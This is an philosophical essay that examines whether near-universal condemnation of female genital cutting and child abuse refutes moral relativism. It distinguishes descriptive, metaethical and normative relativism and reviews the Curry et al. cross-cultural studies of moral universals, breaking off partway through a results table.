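# Universal moral prohibitions as evidence against relativism: genital mutilation and institutionalised child abuse

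## What moral relativism claims

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to the standards of a society or person. A relativist can hold that "polygamy is wrong" is true in one country and false in another, just as "it is raining" can be. The view has had defenders in anthropology and philosophy since the early twentieth century. A common objection is that nearly everyone, everywhere, condemns certain practices, so their wrongness can hardly depend on local standards. Its proponents often cite female genital cutting and institutionalised child abuse as examples.

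Female genital cutting is the removal or injury of part of a girl's or woman's external genitals for non-medical reasons; the World Health Organization calls it female genital mutilation. Institutionalised child abuse is serious harm to children, either as a custom that a society approves or inside institutions that officially forbid it. Using the words "mutilation" and "abuse" already implies condemnation, because "mutilation" implies damage and "abuse" means wrongful treatment. The American philosopher James Rachels (1999), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, notes that people in Togo call the practice excision, while Western newspapers more often write "genital mutilation". David Velleman, a philosopher who defends relativism, writes "female circumcision" and adds in a footnote to *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that the proper term is controversial.

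### From funeral customs to relative truth

The best-known story in the debate comes from Herodotus, the Greek historian of the fifth century BC (trans. A. D. Godley, 1920). Darius, king of Persia, asked the Greeks at his court what price would persuade them to eat their fathers' dead bodies. They answered that no price would. While the Greeks followed through interpreters, he asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, what price would persuade them to burn their fathers' bodies. They cried out that he should not speak of such a horrible act.

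Herodotus tells the story to prove that another Persian king, Cambyses, must have been insane to mock religion and custom. He argues that any nation that could choose among all the customs in the world would pick its own, that only a madman ridicules such attachments, and that the poet Pindar was right that "custom is lord of all". (The Greek word, *nomos*, covers law as well as custom, and another English version has "Law is the king o'er all".) This is a claim about psychology, with advice against mocking customs. Herodotus doesn't write in the passage that eating the dead is right for the Callatiae and wrong for the Greeks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) lists him among the ancients who "appeared to endorse some form of relativism", and the story allows that reading but doesn't require it.

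In *Folkways* (1906), which Rachels quotes at length, the American sociologist William Graham Sumner argued that the notion of right comes only from a people's traditions and that nobody can test those traditions against an independent standard: "In the folkways, whatever is, is right." Sumner explicitly went further than Herodotus, who had observed that peoples differ in what they think right, by concluding that what is right itself differs between peoples, because rightness is only custom. The anthropologist Franz Boas and his students, including Ruth Benedict and Melville Herskovits, gave such ideas a wide audience. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association told the United Nations, then drafting a declaration of human rights, that standards and values "are relative to the culture from which they derive". Many of the association's members disagreed, according to the Internet Encyclopedia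 of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*.

### Three relativisms

Rachels separates six claims in Sumner's position, any of which could be false while others are true. Philosophers now usually sort these claims into three groups.

*Descriptive relativism* is the empirical claim that societies differ in their basic moral judgements, not only in their circumstances or factual beliefs. This definition excludes many apparent moral disagreements. Rachels imagines a people who refuse to eat cows because they believe that a cow may house a dead grandmother's soul. Their neighbours eat beef, but both peoples agree that it is wrong to eat one's grandmother. The funeral story may be a similar case. Rachels suggests that the Callatiae perhaps ate their fathers so that the fathers' spirits would live on in them, in which case both peoples were honouring the dead in the way they thought fitting. The Stanford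 Encyclopedia uses a stricter definition, which counts someone as a descriptive relativist only if they think the disagreements are deep, widespread and much more significant than the agreements. It is less clear than people tend to assume whether societies differ this deeply. In *Relativism*, a chapter of *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Shelly Kagan says of basic moral principles that "we really just don't know".

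*Metaethical relativism*, which philosophers normally just call "relativism", is the claim that moral judgements are true or false only relative to the standards of a society or person. David Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, describes it as the doctrine that there is no single true or most justified morality. Velleman explains it with the word "tall". Someone who is tall for an Mbuti, a member of a central African forest people, may not be tall for a Kikuyu from Kenya, and it makes no sense to ask whether that person is tall without reference to a group. "Wrong" works the same way on this account. The speaker leaves out the group whose standard applies, and the context supplies it. So the Kikuyu can be right when they call female circumcision acceptable, and the Mbuti can be equally right when they condemn it.

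Velleman accepts that, as a consequence, the two peoples are at odds over how to treat young women even though there is no proposition that one affirms and the other denies. Critics find this hard to believe because the two sides seem to contradict each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), some relativists reply that a moral disagreement can be a clash of attitudes, in which each side wants something that the other opposes, even if both statements are true. It is also uncertain what ordinary speakers mean by their moral claims. In some experiments, people were more likely to insist that only one party to a moral dispute could be right when both parties came from the same culture than when they came from very different ones.

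Moral relativists claim that a moral verdict can change with a society's standards even when the circumstances stay the same. This is easy to confuse with relativity to circumstances, which nearly everyone accepts. A utilitarian might approve of polygamy in a society where it makes people happier and condemn it where it makes them miserable. The utilitarian applies the same standard in both cases, and both verdicts are true for everybody. In the comments under the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Cultural relativism and female genital mutilation*, a blog post against relativism, a reader objects that killing is wrong in general but permissible in self-defence, so morality must be relative. The author correctly replies that this is the harmless kind of relativity.

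*Normative relativism* is the claim that one ought not to judge or interfere with societies that have different standards. It is itself a moral claim about how to behave.

Each of the three claims can be true without the others. In the polygamy example, one society might permit the practice while a neighbouring society forbids it.

- An anthropologist studies both and decides that the difference goes all the way down to basic values. She also thinks that the permissive society is simply mistaken, and says so. She is a descriptive relativist only.
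- A philosopher lives at a later date, when every society on earth has come to forbid polygamy for the same basic reasons. He still thinks that the ban is true only relative to the standards people happen to have. If those standards also tell people to stamp out any polygamy that reappears, he has to grant that, relative to them, people ought to interfere. He is a metaethical relativist only.
- A judge believes that moral truths are the same for everyone and that societies hardly differ in their basic values. Among the truths that bind everyone she counts a duty not to pass judgement on foreign codes or meddle with them. She is a normative relativist only.

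Universal prohibitions would not by themselves refute metaethical relativism. Kagan points out that even if all actual societies happened to accept the same moral code, a relativist would say that they could have accepted another. Complete agreement would refute descriptive relativism, but it would only remove the usual reason for believing metaethical relativism.

In everyday argument people conflate the three, most often when they claim that relativism supports tolerance. The Oxford post defines cultural relativism as the view that standards vary, that no universal standard exists and that "consequently" it is a mistake to criticise other cultures. Most philosophers reject that inference. Metaethical relativists deny that any moral truths bind everyone, so they cannot present tolerance as one. They can only say that people ought to be tolerant relative to codes that include tolerance, and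 some codes don't. Wong, himself a relativist, agrees that a further premise is necessary and once proposed the principle that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them. If relativism is true, that principle forbids more interference than it otherwise would, because a justification that appeals to one society's values may give another society no reason to accept it. But the principle is itself a moral one, and Wong took it from Kant, who was not a relativist. Relativism and tolerance may still be linked psychologically. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites survey research in which people who accept relativism tend to be somewhat more tolerant.

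### The cultural differences argument

Why believe metaethical relativism at all? Rachels thinks that most people who accept it have been moved by a single inference, which he names the cultural differences argument. In the funeral case it runs:

1. The Greeks believed that it was wrong to eat the dead, and the Callatiae believed that it was right.
2. Therefore, eating the dead is neither objectively right nor objectively wrong. It is a matter of opinion, and opinion varies from culture to culture.

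In the general version, the first line becomes "different cultures have different moral codes" and the second becomes "there is no objective truth in morality".

Rachels objects that the conclusion does not follow from the premise. The premise is about what people believe, while the conclusion is about what is true, and people can believe things that are false. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat and others that it is round. Nobody infers from this that the earth has no shape of its own, because the obvious explanation is that some of those societies were wrong. Either the Greeks or the Callatiae may likewise have been wrong about how to treat the dead. Rachels does not claim that this shows the conclusion is false, only that the premise does not prove it.

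This objection is logically decisive, but it is weaker against relativists than it looks, because the better ones don't argue that way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the textbook version of the argument an oversimplification. On its account, awareness of diversity casts doubt on the idea of a single true morality and encourages people to see their own as one among many. Velleman says outright that incompatible norms, together with everyone's failure so far to show that any one set is universally valid, do not prove that no universal morality exists. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the argument a more serious form in 1977. He granted that disagreement alone proves nothing, since scientists disagree too, but he attributed scientific disagreement to speculation based on inadequate evidence. He thought differences between moral codes were easier to explain as products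 of different ways of life than as distorted perceptions of objective values.

The flat earth example doesn't refute that argument, which is about the best explanation of moral disagreement. An objectivist has to offer a rival explanation, such as ignorance, self-interest, habit or fear, and show that it fits the cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also doubts that the absence of objective truth explains very much. Brazilians love soccer and Pakistanis prefer cricket, but nobody would explain this by saying that no sport is objectively superior.

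Rachels's point that disagreement about a question does not show that it has no true answer also creates a problem for his own side, because agreement does not show that the question has a true answer or that people have found it. An argument from universal condemnation to objective wrongness therefore needs a premise about why people agree, just as Mackie's argument needs one about why they disagree.

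### The rivals of relativism

Relativism is one of several accounts of what moral judgements are and whether any of them are true. Four others matter here.

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral judgements are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. On this view, everyone alive could approve of slavery and still be mistaken.

*Error theory*, which was Mackie's own conclusion, is the view that moral judgements are meant to state truths but are never true, much as an atheist thinks claims about God's wishes are never true. The encyclopedia article *Error theory* says that error theorists also deny that there are non-objective moral facts that could make these judgements true. Local standards would be facts of that sort, so this denial separates error theory from relativism.

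*Expressivism* is the view that moral judgements express attitudes and do not describe anything. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer held that saying "stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Later expressivists have tried to show that people can still reason with such judgements as if they were true.

*Constructivism* is the view that there are moral truths, and that what people accept, agree to or would agree to makes them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses a diamond's value to illustrate how a fact can depend on minds. The diamond is worth $1,000 only because of what people think, although it is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks.

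Philosophers disagree about how to classify relativism. The *Moral Anti-Realism* entry argues that its proper opposite is absolutism, the view that moral truths are the same for everyone, and that a relativist could be a realist. Someone might believe, for example, that different castes have different duties, and that this is true whatever anyone thinks. This position is possible but unusual. In the most common version of relativism, as Kagan describes it, a moral code is valid for a society because enough of its members accept it. That version is a social form of constructivism, and so a form of anti-realism, the family of views that deny mind-independent moral truths. But many constructivists are not relativists. They may think, for instance, that moral truths are the principles every rational person would accept, which would be the same in every society.

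If no moral judgement is true for one society and false for another, relativism is false, but realism is only one of the views that remain. An error theorist agrees that moral truth does not vary between societies, because on this view there are no moral truths. An expressivist can condemn genital cutting wherever it happens, since people can have attitudes towards practices in other societies. A non-relativist constructivist can say that it is wrong everywhere because no rational person would accept a principle that permits it. To establish realism, a critic of relativism therefore also needs separate arguments against these three views.

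## Two arguments against relativism from condemned practices

Critics of relativism base two arguments on practices like female genital cutting. The *counterexample argument* starts from the conviction that the practice is wrong even where people approve of it. The *convergence argument* starts from the number of societies that condemn it. People often treat the two as one argument, although they rest on different facts and count against different kinds of relativism.

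By the 1990s, genital cutting had become the standard example. Yael Tamir (1996) wrote in *Digest* that it had replaced cannibalism, slavery and suttee, the Indian custom of widow-burning, in philosophical debates about multiculturalism. *Between Moral Relativism and Moral Hypocrisy* (Earp 2016) quotes the anthropologist Richard Shweder's complaint in 2002 that merely asking "What about FGM?" had come to pass for a decisive argument against pluralism and tolerance. The example is still used in a 2025 post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, *Kathleen Stock on female genital mutilation, cultural relativism*, which relays a British philosopher's recent criticism of relativism about the practice. Shweder's example question leaves the premises of the argument unstated, and finding them takes some work.

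### The premises

The counterexample argument runs:

1. If relativism is true, a practice is right in any society whose standards approve of it.
2. The standards of some societies approve of female genital cutting.
3. So if relativism is true, female genital cutting is right in those societies.
4. Female genital cutting is not right in those societies.
5. So relativism is false.

The argument is valid, and scientists use the same reasoning when they reject a hypothesis because it predicts something that doesn't happen. Critics usually write "genital mutilation" in these premises, which makes premise 4 look almost true by definition and premise 2 hard to believe, since people who approve of the practice don't think they are mutilating anyone. If critics use the neutral name instead, they have to defend both premises.

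The convergence argument runs:

1. Nearly all societies condemn the practice.
2. If moral standards were only cultural inventions, such wide agreement would be very unlikely.
3. So something beyond culture probably constrains moral judgement about the practice.

This argument is probabilistic. Its second premise depends on how far societies reached their verdicts independently, just as matching descriptions of a stranger are better evidence that he exists when the witnesses haven't compared notes. The conclusion is also vague, because "something beyond culture" could be a human need, a common emotion or an objective moral truth, and realists need a further step to show that it is an objective moral truth.

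### What follows from a society's approval

Whether relativism implies that cutting is right wherever people approve of it depends on whose standards count. In *Cultural Relativism*, John Tilley (2000) distinguishes two views that relativists tend to confuse. According to *agent relativism*, an action is right if it fits the norms of the agent's culture. According to *appraiser relativism*, a moral statement is true if it fits the norms of the speaker's culture.

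Suppose a mother has her daughter cut in a society whose norms approve of cutting, and a Norwegian, whose society's norms forbid it, says she did wrong. The Norwegian is mistaken according to agent relativism, because the mother's norms decide the matter, but right according to appraiser relativism, because the Norwegian's norms do. So premise 1 of the counterexample argument is true of agent relativism and false of appraiser relativism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about stoning adulterers, which is right relative to the standards of ancient Israel and wrong relative to those of modern liberals. A relativist who is a modern liberal can still condemn stoning, but has to give up the claim that a neutral standard supports the liberal view.

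A critic can repair the argument by applying it to what the mother says. If appraiser relativism is true, her claim that cutting is right is true. The critic replies that her claim is not true, so appraiser relativism is false too. Tilley (1998) gives examples of this kind in *The Problem for Normative Cultural Relativism*. In one, someone finds "Torturing people for recreation is morally good" scrawled on a wall. Tilley points out that an appraiser relativist cannot form an intelligent opinion about whether the sentence is true without first finding out who wrote it, since its truth depends on the writer's culture. Most people would feel able to judge the sentence without knowing who wrote it.

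A more cautious relativism escapes both versions. Tilley defines cultural relativism as the claim that no moral judgement is valid for every culture, which leaves open what makes a judgement valid for a particular culture. In his example, Claire buys veal in a society whose norms permit it, and later decides that she did wrong. Agent and appraiser relativists must say that her later judgement is mistaken. A cautious relativist can allow that "buying veal is wrong" is valid for her culture even though its norms permit it.

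But that position has another weakness, since a single moral judgement that held everywhere would refute it. Tilley's candidate is "It's morally right to breathe occasionally". A relativist might accept this as too trivial to matter. Tilley calls that an enormous concession, because if one moral judgement can be true for everybody, nothing about moral judgements as such stops others, including contentious ones, from being true for everybody. A critic could then try to show that "cutting is wrong" is one of these universal truths. The critic would still have a good deal to do, but the relativist could no longer dismiss the attempt in advance.

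In *Relativists and Hypocrites*, Jamie Lindemann Nelson also questions how much intuitive counterexamples can achieve. To Nelson, a theory seems to have "gone off the rails somewhere" if it implies that neither side is at fault when people disagree over burning someone to death for being Jewish. But Nelson doubts that relativists have to call such disputes faultless. If some practices are so terrible that they seem to merit condemnation everywhere, perhaps moral frameworks generally provide grounds for condemning them, whether or not the people who live by those frameworks notice. Germans in the Nazi period, for example, had access to moral traditions that repudiated murderous anti-Semitism. Nelson adds, drawing on Earp, that several kinds of genital cutting are controversial within the cultures that practise them.

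This shifts the problem to premise 2. A custom can be common, and its defenders can dominate public life, even if the society's moral standards, when thought through, don't support it. Nelson's suggestion may well fit many real cases, but it doesn't protect relativism in general, because relativism itself doesn't guarantee that every moral framework would withdraw support from a terrible practice on reflection. If a framework's standards supported such a practice even when thought through, the counterexample argument would apply to that framework with full force.

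### How critics support the verdict

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, that cutting is not right even where people approve of it. Earp names Martha Nussbaum and Ruth Macklin among the philosophers who hold that the practice is wrong in every cultural setting, or something close to that. He cites Loretta Kopelman on its use as a counterexample to relativism, and Nelson takes an example from Simon Blackburn. These philosophers support the verdict in different ways, and they don't all use it against the same view.

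Blackburn comes closest to relying on the verdict alone. In the relativism chapter of *Being Good*, his short introduction to ethics, he describes the genital cutting of young girls in some North African countries and writes "that is not OK, anywhere or anytime". He mentions the girls' terror and pain and the loss of sexual pleasure, but doesn't derive the verdict from a general theory. Because he is an expressivist rather than a moral realist, he can condemn a practice everywhere without supposing that a mind-independent fact supports his verdict.

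Blackburn also makes a separate complaint about relativism in *Truth: A Guide*. He imagines that he opposes fox-hunting, someone called Genghis approves of it, and a relativist points to the hidden forces that shaped each of them. Blackburn and Genghis could discuss which forces are more admirable, but deciding that is much the same as deciding whether to ban hunting. They are back where they started, and the relativist's contribution was "just a distraction". If Blackburn is right, relativism gives someone who condemns genital cutting no reason to stop condemning it, but this doesn't show that relativism is false.

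Nussbaum and Macklin argue from general principles to particular practices. In *Sex and Social Justice* (1999), Nussbaum asserts that there are universal obligations to protect human functioning and its dignity, and that women have equal dignity (the passage is reproduced in The Hand Mirror's *Friday Feminist Martha C Nussbaum*, 2010). She writes that "any tradition that denies these things is unjust", and she includes Western traditions. On this approach, cutting is wrong because it violates a general principle, and readers who doubt the principle will want an argument for it before they accept its application to cutting.

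Her chapter on genital mutilation in the same book, "Judging Other Cultures", mostly answers four specific objections to criticising the practice, though it is often listed among the refutations of relativism. She sets aside the general relativist thesis, which she dealt with in an earlier chapter. One of the four objections is that nobody should criticise another culture until their own has got rid of comparable evils. Nussbaum asks whether Americans should have kept quiet about apartheid because racism persisted in the United States. That is an effective reply to people who think they have no business judging, but a metaethical relativist who was already willing to judge could accept it.

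Macklin, a bioethicist, argues from human rights in her book *Against Relativism* (1999). According to a summary by CBHD, a bioethics centre, she holds that if ethics is relative to cultures, there cannot be any fundamental human rights. Anyone who is sure that such rights exist must then reject relativism. This argument works like the counterexample argument, but it appeals to a whole class of moral claims instead of one verdict about one practice, so the relativist has more to deny. Macklin's universalism is less rigid than her book's title might suggest, because she distinguishes ethical universals from ethical absolutes and accepts that universal principles are compatible with a variety of local interpretations.

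Kopelman's 1994 article *Female Circumcision/Genital Mutilation and Ethical Relativism* opposes the view that cultural approval makes an act right. She argues that people in different cultures share methods of inquiry and some aims, such as health. Outsiders can therefore check the reasons that practising communities give, such as that cutting keeps girls clean and healthy, against medical evidence. Kopelman tries to rely on less than Blackburn, who relies on the reader's reaction, or Nussbaum, who relies on a principle of dignity. As far as she can, she argues from things that defenders of the practice already accept.

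Rachels makes a similar argument. He notes that defenders of cutting say it makes wives faithful or benefits families in other ways. In claiming that it does good, they accept that it matters whether a practice helps or harms the people it affects. He concludes that any culture's practices can be judged by this standard, and that no culture would see it as foreign, because every viable culture values its members' welfare.

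### Does the counterexample argument beg the question?

An agent relativist can accept that the theory makes cutting right in some societies, and deny premise 4. What can the critic say then?

If premise 4 means only that cutting is wrong by the critic's own standards, the relativist can agree with it, and nothing follows against relativism. If it means that cutting is wrong there whatever standards anyone holds, it directly contradicts relativism. A convinced relativist then has no more reason to grant the premise than to grant the conclusion, so the argument begs the question against them.

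It doesn't follow that the argument is useless. The premises of any valid argument against a view together rule out that view, and if that were a fault, nobody could ever refute anything. The fault is having no reason to believe a premise except a prior belief in the conclusion. Most people who think that cutting is wrong in the societies that practise it reached that view by thinking about what happens to the girl, not through metaethics. Someone who has that conviction and is undecided about relativism can reasonably count it against the theory.

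This reply resembles one that the English philosopher G. E. Moore gave to sceptics about the external world. Hume's principles implied that Moore could not know that the pencil in front of him existed. Moore answered that he did know it, so the principles were false. He was more certain that the pencil existed than he was of any philosophical premise used against it. A critic of relativism can similarly argue that we are more certain that cutting is wrong than we are of the case for relativism, so we should reject relativism. Rachels reports that many thinkers reject the theory on this kind of ground. They find it implausible on its face, and it prevents them from condemning slavery and anti-Semitism wherever they occur.

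Later in the same chapter, Rachels himself gives a reason to be cautious about strong moral convictions. He describes someone brought up to believe that homosexuality is immoral, who hears the arguments against this belief and still can't shake the feeling that it is true. He warns that such feelings may be only the result of cultural conditioning. Anyone who says this about one conviction needs to explain why it doesn't apply to others that feel just as firm.

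An opponent who is certain that parents everywhere ought to have their daughters cut could argue in the same way that relativism makes it right for Norwegians to leave their daughters uncut, that this is not right, and that relativism is therefore false. The opponent and the Norwegian critic both reject relativism, but their convictions cannot both be true in the way they intend. If they are right that relativism is false, at least one of them is certain of something false. This shows that certainty alone is a poor guide here, though it doesn't rescue relativism. The critic needs some reason to trust one conviction over the other, such as better information about the effects of cutting or more attention to the girls' own experience.

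Another difficulty is that people may be very sure that genital cutting is wrong but much less sure that it is wrong independently of every standard. Only the second belief contradicts relativism, and it is closer to a philosophical theory than to a gut reaction. The experiments on disputes within and between cultures suggest that ordinary speakers don't consistently treat moral claims as absolute. Moore's argument about his pencil avoids this difficulty because hardly anyone thinks that a pencil might exist only relative to a society.

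Kopelman and Rachels avoid begging the question against people who defend cutting, because they argue from aims that those people share. But if cutting damages health in a society that values health, it fails by that society's own standards, and a relativist can agree with that. Rachels would answer that every viable culture holds the welfare standard, so it is neutral between them. The relativist will reply that the standard applies to these cultures because they hold it. Of the two arguments, the one from shared aims is more persuasive in a practising community but less damaging to relativism.

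### Opposite facts

The counterexample and convergence arguments are compatible. The first requires a society that approves of the practice, and the second requires that almost no society does. If three societies in two hundred approved of cutting, a critic of relativism could cite those three for the first argument and the remaining 197 for the second.

The same evidence still strengthens one argument and weakens the other. Each additional society that sincerely approves of cutting makes it harder to dismiss the implication as a remote possibility, but leaves less agreement for the convergence argument to explain. Critics who defend the convergence argument may say that people in practising societies don't know the medical facts, or that many follow the custom because they fear for their daughters' marriage prospects. Any such explanation, if it is right, suggests that those societies' basic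 standards don't really support the practice. This helps the convergence argument, but it means critics can no longer cite those societies in the counterexample argument.

In the case of cutting, a critic can easily miss this by changing the meaning of "society" partway through the argument. Earp notes that the United Nations General Assembly unanimously passed a resolution against the practice in 2012, which shows near-universal official condemnation by governments. Earp also describes communities that celebrate the procedure with ceremonies welcoming girls into adult life. If "society" means a state, the convergence argument looks strong, but an approving society is hard to find. If it means a community, approving societies exist, but the unanimous vote no longer measures what societies believe. Even high rates of cutting are only evidence of conduct, since parents can follow a custom they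 dislike.

The critic could instead use an imaginary society, because relativism is a theory about what makes practices right and so has consequences for societies that don't exist. Tilley invents a culture whose norms require each family to kill its first-born child, because people believe that nothing else will reduce the frequency of plagues. One member of the culture studies disease and finds that the killings make no difference. Agent relativism implies that her discovery has no bearing on whether the killings are right, because the norms are still in force. Tilley finds this absurd, and the example works even if no real society approves of such a custom.

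A universally condemned practice can serve in both arguments if the critic imagines a society that approves of it. A critic could say that every actual society condemns torture for amusement, which supports the convergence argument, and that relativism would make such torture right in a society that approved of it, which is the counterexample. But an imaginary counterexample lacks the force of a real one. A relativist can reply that people who sincerely approved of such torture would be so unlike any we know that our reactions to them prove little. Female genital cutting became the favourite counterexample because some societies really do approve of it, but that approval makes it a poor choice for the convergence argument. Child abuse inside institutions that officially forbid it suits the convergence argument better but is a poor counterexample, because the surrounding society condemns it.

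### Which relativism each argument reaches

The counterexample argument opposes metaethical relativism, not descriptive relativism. Its second premise describes a society that approves of what others condemn, as a descriptive relativist would expect, although the difference might come from factual beliefs rather than basic values. The argument applies to agent relativism in its current form and to appraiser relativism once the critic rewords it. In both cases, it will persuade only people who already trust its moral verdict more than they trust relativism.

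The objection's effect on normative relativism is more straightforward. The Internet Encyclopedia finds it compelling against the view that people may judge what happens in a society only by that society's own norms, since that view does require outsiders to accept the local verdict on cutting. But normative relativists also oppose interference, and the objection fails against that part of their view. Rachels distinguishes judging a custom morally deficient from deciding to announce the fact, campaign against it, apply diplomatic pressure or send in the army. Someone can make the judgement and still think that every one of those measures would do more harm than good.

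The convergence argument counts most directly against descriptive relativism, but each case of agreement adds only a little evidence. Societies can agree about one practice and still disagree deeply about nearly everything else, so a critic would have to find many such cases to show that societies share their basic values. The argument does not bear directly on normative relativism, and, as Kagan pointed out, metaethical relativism could be true even if moral agreement were complete.

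## What makes a prohibition universal, and what cross-cultural studies show

The convergence argument begins with the premise that nearly all societies condemn a particular practice. To check this, an investigator has to decide what counts as condemnation and whose condemnation to include. Different decisions can give very different counts of the societies that condemn the practice.

### Laws, beliefs and conduct

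The prohibition on lying is close to universal in professed belief, but not in law or conduct. Almost everyone will say that lying is usually wrong but lies anyway. Few legal systems forbid lying in general, though many punish particular kinds, such as perjury and fraud. Female genital cutting is a different case, because governments condemned it unanimously at the United Nations while some communities celebrate it.

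Conduct is the hardest of these to interpret. People break rules they sincerely accept, so violations don't show that a prohibition is missing. People also avoid some acts, such as eating gravel, for reasons other than social condemnation, so an absence of violations doesn't show that a prohibition exists.

A prohibition can also exist in every society without every person accepting it. Probably no rule has everyone's support, and the convergence argument doesn't need one that does. But statements about what "a society" condemns obscure whose view is being reported. An anthropologist who interviews the elders may report their view as that of the whole people, even though their daughters would dispute it.

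A rule that everyone accepts may not protect everyone. Two hostile tribes may each forbid theft among their own members but admire a successful raid on the other. When critics of relativism speak of universal wrongs, they usually mean violations of rules that protect all human beings, and such rules are much rarer than rules that protect only a group's own members.

### The trouble with the word "abuse"

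A majority anywhere would agree that "child abuse is wrong", but the sentence amounts to "wrongful treatment of children is wrong". A father who beats his son for disobedience can agree with it and add that he has never abused a child. "Murder" and "cruelty" have the same defect. *Folk Moral Objectivism* reports experiments in which people judged harmful acts to be objectively wrong much more often when the description presented them as unjust. They were partly responding to the injustice the experimenters had written into the story.

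A more neutral version would be "adults may not cause children severe pain for no benefit". This isn't empty, because one can describe a society that permits it, and quite possibly no such society has ever existed. But parents who have their daughters cut can accept it as well, since they believe that cutting brings a benefit. The word "benefit" covers over everything they and their critics disagree about. Agreement shrinks as the description becomes more specific:

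- "Adults may not cause a child severe pain unless it improves the child's health" rules out painful initiation rites, which some communities value as a passage to adulthood.
- "Adults may not hit a child to make it obey" divides parents within a single street.
- "Adults may not cut a healthy child's genitals" condemns the circumcision of boys, which a great many opponents of female genital cutting accept.

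Extra detail can also restore agreement if it removes every excuse. Nearly everyone would condemn a man who burned a baby for his own amusement, although this description is very specific. Agreement depends on whether the wording leaves room for a justification that somebody believes in. So a critic of relativism can't use agreement on a vague rule, or on an inexcusable case, as evidence of agreement about a custom that has defenders.

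### Seven rules in sixty societies

Philosophers long argued about moral universals from travellers' tales and single examples. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tried to quantify the evidence. They hold that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property.

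Their evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, which are descriptions of a people usually written by an anthropologist who has lived among them. They sampled 60 societies from six regions. For each, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of material and the work of a trained ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. They used indexes and keyword searches to find 3,460 paragraphs about morality in 603 sources.

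Two authors read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or morally bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. Agreement between the two sets of codings was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was highest for property, at 0.75. It was very low for fairness, at 0.14, because the third coder had counted sharing in general. The three coders then resolved all their differences through discussion.

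Curry and colleagues ended with 962 observations, 961 positive and one negative. The negative one came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admire open stealing because it shows that the thief is not afraid of other people's power. Curry and colleagues interpret this as admiration for dominance outweighing respect for property, and they note that seven other paragraphs show the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

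The ratio of 961 to 1 counts passages, not societies. The study found approval of respect for property in 90 per cent of the 60 societies, but approval of fair division in only nine, or 15 per cent. The average society had 4.4 of the seven values. The study attributes many of the gaps to thin records, which is reasonable, since better-documented societies tended to show more of the values. Still, the data are good evidence that hardly any society despises these behaviours, and weaker evidence that every society has a rule in favour of them.

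Evaluative words are a problem here too. Coders were told to give a positive score for the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights". An ethnographer whose hosts disapproved of favouring relatives would probably have written "nepotism" instead of "family loyalty", so this loaded vocabulary makes approval easier to find than disapproval. Many of the passages describe plainly what people praise and blame, so the wording can hardly explain the whole result, but it makes the ratio look more impressive than it should.

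### What the seven rules permit

None of the seven rules forbids harming children. The nearest is the duty to help kin, for which the coding instructions give "being a loving mother" and "being a protective father" as examples. A mother who has her daughter cut so that the girl can marry may believe she is being a loving mother. The instructions also list adopting local conventions under group loyalty, obedience to those higher in a hierarchy under respect, and the ability to withstand pain under bravery. A family could therefore follow four of the seven rules by arranging a painful rite that the elders demand, and all seven could be universal even if many societies approved of genital cutting. The rule of deference is a particular problem for anyone citing this research against child abuse, because Curry and colleagues suggest that it may explain why some people think it honourable to punish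 children who defy their parents' choice of a spouse.

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the article, objected that the theory had missed something more basic. His intuition is that punching a stranger in the face would be strongly condemned in any community on earth. He points out that even the youngest babies psychologists can test respond to physical attacks as wrong. The authors replied that harm is not a foundational moral violation in their theory, which predicts that people will condemn harm that undermines cooperation, such as battery, approve of harm that supports it, such as punishment and self-defence, and treat harm in some kinds of competition as neutral.

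Both sides were predicting, since the coders had not looked for attitudes to harm. But the reply fits what happens to the rule "adults may not cause children pain" once people mention exceptions. Condemnation of the punch in Bloom's story is nearly universal partly because the victim is a stranger who has done nothing. If the reply is right, there is no universal prohibition on harm as such, only on harm that a society regards as unjustified.

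Bloom also wondered what could refute the theory. Some utilitarians deny that family ties have any special moral weight, and some anarchists reject deference to superiors. The authors answered that their survey had looked for such views and found none, so these people are probably outliers. That is a fair answer about societies, but it confirms that the findings don't extend to every person. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, argued that many moral rules do damage and have nothing to do with cooperation, citing India's ban on killing cows. The authors replied that strategies for cooperation can misfire, and that Hindus may regard the cow as a member of the family.

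The relativist David Wong pointed out that the study could not measure how societies resolve conflicts between the seven values. Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, taught that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both men valued family and justice but gave opposite advice. Curry and colleagues accept the limitation. Their impression from reading the material was that societies share the values but rank them differently, with family coming before the group in some places and after it in others. If that is so, the study counts against the idea that societies have nothing in common morally, but it is compatible with a more moderate descriptive relativism, in which societies differ about what to do when shared values conflict, such as when obeying the elders means causing a child pain.

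### Counting words in 256 societies

Because reading thousands of paragraphs is slow, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) automated the work in *Moral universals*. They compiled 14 lists of English words and phrases, one of virtues and one of vices for each of the seven rules. The list of reciprocity virtues includes "kept her promise", and the list of family vices includes "child abandonment". They then used a program to calculate what percentage of the words in a paragraph came from each list, and ran it on 9,653 paragraphs indexed under ethics, which covered 256 societies, including the original 60.

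To turn percentages into a yes or no for each society, they fitted a statistical model to the earlier codings and applied it to the rest. The table compares the results. (The word lists for bravery also include generosity, so that row doesn't compare like with like.)

| Rule | Coders, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78% | 88% | 78% |
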